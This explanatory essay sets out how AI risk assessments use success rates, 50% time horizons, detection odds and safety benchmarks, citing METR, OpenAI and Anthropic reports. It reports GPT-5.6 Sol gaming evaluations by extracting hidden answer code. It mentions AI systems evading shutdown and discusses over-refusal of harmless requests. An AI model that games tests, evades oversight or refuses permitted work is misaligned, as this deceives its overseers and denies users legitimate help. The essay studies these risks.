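| Correlation ρ between attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
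| 0 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 6.8% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 5.1% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The bottom rows are reassuring only if the attacker has a particular target. An attacker who doesn't care which network they break into can try each of 100 unrelated targets once, and the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63%, whatever the correlation between repeated attempts on the same target. All-or-nothing results help this attacker, because a method that has worked once on a target will keep working on it.

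An attacker can also make attempts less alike by changing the instructions, the scaffold or the AI system. METR considered a similar case in its November 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It calculated that a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent on each task would have a horizon of about 10 hours. METR warns that this figure is biased upwards, because the calculation selects the luckiest agent after the results are known and may include runs in which agents cheated. METR also doubts that anyone could build such an agent if it had only one attempt per task. But someone who can run all the agents and recognise a correct result doesn't need to know in advance which agent is best.

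Failed attempts are not always free, however. If each failure carries a chance d of exposing the attacker, and exposure ends the attempts, the chance of ever succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

Suppose an AI system keeps attempting a harmful task until it succeeds or is caught. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 1% chance of detection, the system has about a 50% chance of succeeding before it is caught. Raising the chance of detection to 10% lowers this to about 9%. Monitoring can therefore reduce the danger considerably without changing what the system can do.

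Many kinds of serious harm also take several steps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on three AI systems it released in July, cites this as part of the case for putting safeguards along the whole chain. Suppose an attack needs five steps and each attempt at a step has a 50% chance of success. The chance of completing all five without a failure is about 3%. If any failure means starting again from the first step, the attacker needs 62 attempted steps on average. If the attacker can repeat only the failed step, the average is 10. Barriers are therefore much more effective when they also prevent an attacker from resuming at the failed step.

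### How safety assessments use success rates

METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used the 50% horizon to argue that two dangers were still remote: AI systems that speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, and AI systems that can acquire resources, run themselves and avoid shutdown. Because either danger could arise before a public release, METR tried to estimate an upper limit on how capable OpenAI's systems might become in the following six months.

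METR resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible horizons and growth rates. It also moved the starting point back by 60 days, in case OpenAI had used an equally capable system internally before the release. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR judged that most reasonable variants of the method would give a figure below 20 hours.

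METR expected even the best of these systems to fail more than half of the tasks that take an expert over 20 hours. It expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so they would also fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks. METR argued that a tenfold speed-up would require almost complete automation, because reviewing and correcting AI-written code in detail probably takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it. To survive independently, a system would have to work reliably while others tried to stop it. METR added that agents usually do worse in real settings than on its benchmark, citing agents that solved hour-long coding problems but made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

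A 50% level is defensible for these two dangers because both require long stretches of work with few failures. The margin was also large, since 20 hours is about seven times the measured horizon. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes, both still far below 20 hours.

The same reasoning would not rule out a harm that needs only one success. An AI system with a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes and a slope of 1 has a 40% chance of completing a 20-hour task, and a 79% chance of completing it at least once in three independent attempts. METR's assessment did not cover misuse, such as help with biological weapons, where the chance of a single success would matter most.

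By June 2026, the horizon could no longer support an argument of this kind. On OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found a higher rate of cheating than on any public AI system it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the system extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The 50% horizon depended on how METR scored such runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
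|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that Sol could not fully automate AI research on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. The right way to score a cheating run also depends on the decision. An employer who wants the job done as instructed should count it as a failure. Someone worried about break-ins should be more interested in the cheating than in the task, because finding a flaw in the test environment is a relevant skill.

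OpenAI defines danger levels by what an AI system can do rather than by a success rate. The GPT-5.6 system card places the systems below Critical, the highest level for cybersecurity, because they could not carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets without help. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra announced that Astra had reached Critical. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out new attacks on many well-defended targets with little human guidance. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that Astra's successor has the same cybersecurity rating.

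A description of this kind avoids the mistake of treating everything below 50% as safe. A system that succeeds at such an attack once in 20 attempts can sensibly be called capable of it. But the strength of the evidence that a system could not carry out the attack depends on how many attempts were made. Twenty-nine independent attempts without a success are compatible with a success rate of almost 10%, and at that rate ten more attempts would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one success.

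When OpenAI tests whether people can talk an AI system out of its refusals, it reports the defence's worst-case success rate for a given attacker budget, measured in attempts. With a large budget, the system must withstand every scenario and the grading program must judge each one correctly, so OpenAI expects these results to vary more. If a grader wrongly marks one harmless response in 200 as harmful, and its errors are independent, a perfect defence would be graded as surviving all 100 attempts only 61% of the time.

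For everyday use, OpenAI reports rates of unsafe replies per 100,000 conversation turns. Before releasing Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and used automatic labels to count the unsafe ones. It estimated that 8.6 replies in 100,000 would violate its harassment policy. That is a success rate of 99.99% per reply, but an organisation whose staff exchange 10,000 turns with the system would have about a 58% chance of at least one violation if violations were independent. A test of a few hundred conversations would probably have found no violations.

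### An estimate close to its threshold

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* has since proposed judging the risk from AI research differently, by measuring how much automation speeds up the growth of capabilities inside a company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises a threshold of this kind in Anthropic's safety policy. To reach it, the company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

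Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. Dividing one growth rate by another removes the index's arbitrary unit, but still assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

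An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't show whether the true figure is above 2. If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it is above 2 is about 40%. As with delegating a task, the right threshold for acting depends on how bad each mistake would be. If failing to take necessary precautions would be nine times as bad as taking unnecessary ones, a company should take precautions once the chance of having crossed the threshold exceeds 10%.

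By this rule, it matters little whether the best estimate is just below or just above 2. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the true figure exceeded 2, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July systems was low, but finds it plausible that those systems had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the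 doubling threshold in its policy. Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed that threshold.

### Safety benchmarks and the cost of refusing

The success rates so far measure what AI systems can do. The eight safety benchmarks on which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested up to 192 systems measure how AI systems behave, and a "success" on most of them is a refusal of a harmful request. The three factors that explain 77% of the variance between systems' abilities, estimated from the 134 systems with complete results, are:

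- refusal strictness, which raises scores on three benchmarks of harmful requests (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB) and lowers them on OR-Bench-Hard, where the right response is to answer a harmless request that looks harmful
- truthfulness, from TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, which is almost unrelated to refusal strictness
- contextual harm, from AdvBench and a benchmark of health requests

The researchers chose the factor names themselves as summaries, and they could not clearly decide between two factors and three. AdvBench and the health benchmark are also the only two of the eight benchmarks that score responses by matching fixed text strings, so the contextual harm factor may partly reflect the scoring method.

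The conflict between refusing and answering is much clearer. Ability on HarmBench correlates at 0.89 with ability on SORRY-Bench, and both correlate at −0.67 to −0.77 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard. An average over all eight benchmarks counts refusal several times, so a developer could raise the average by making a system refuse more requests of every kind.

The weights in any combined score should reflect how bad each kind of error is and how common each kind of request is. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. System A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while system B refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones. In 100,000 requests, A complies with one harmful request and wrongly refuses 39,960 harmless ones, while B complies with five and wrongly refuses 4,995. A is better only if complying with a harmful request is more than about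 8,700 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. That may be true for requests about biological weapons, but it seems unlikely for requests to write an insult.

On a HarmBench item, the 50% point is the ability at which the fitted chance of refusing is 50%, so a system at that point is as likely to comply with the harmful request as to refuse it. This point doesn't reflect any judgement about what failure rate is acceptable. If the item's discrimination is 1, a 99% chance of refusing requires an ability 4.6 units higher. The scale also depends on which AI systems took part, so adding many cautious ones could lower a system's estimated ability even if its behaviour didn't change.

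The items that matter most for safety may have no 50% point. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had to remove items on which every system got the same result, because those items can't distinguish between systems. A harmful request that every system fulfils would be removed too, even though it would be the most alarming item in the benchmark. They also collected only one response per item, at temperature 0, so their ability estimates can't show how often a system would comply if someone kept trying.

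The method works well for detecting differences and changes. A developer can use a short test of items near a system's 50% point to see whether an update or a new system prompt has changed its behaviour. The same fits can flag systems with unusual patterns of responses. But to decide whether a system is safe enough to release, a developer needs its failure rate on the requests people will actually make. As Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out, reproducing a benchmark's score with fewer items does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

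### Where 50% is the right level

The 50% point is hard to improve on for tracking progress, because runs with uncertain outcomes are the most informative and a few broken tasks barely move it. METR's lead author adds that METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds makes little difference to the trend.

A 50% horizon can help an evaluator judge whether a new AI system is on trend. For instance, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon fell between the values predicted by doubling times of seven months and four months, which supported METR's view that the model was an ordinary improvement. The horizon can also help a buyer choose which system to try on work that is quick to check.

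The 50% horizon is also useful for deciding when to prepare, if other evidence shows roughly which horizon would be dangerous. If precautions take a year to put in place and horizons double every 4.3 months, the horizon will grow about sevenfold by the time they are ready. A company should therefore start preparing when the measured horizon is a seventh of the dangerous length, or a fourteenth if the measurement could be too low by a factor of two.
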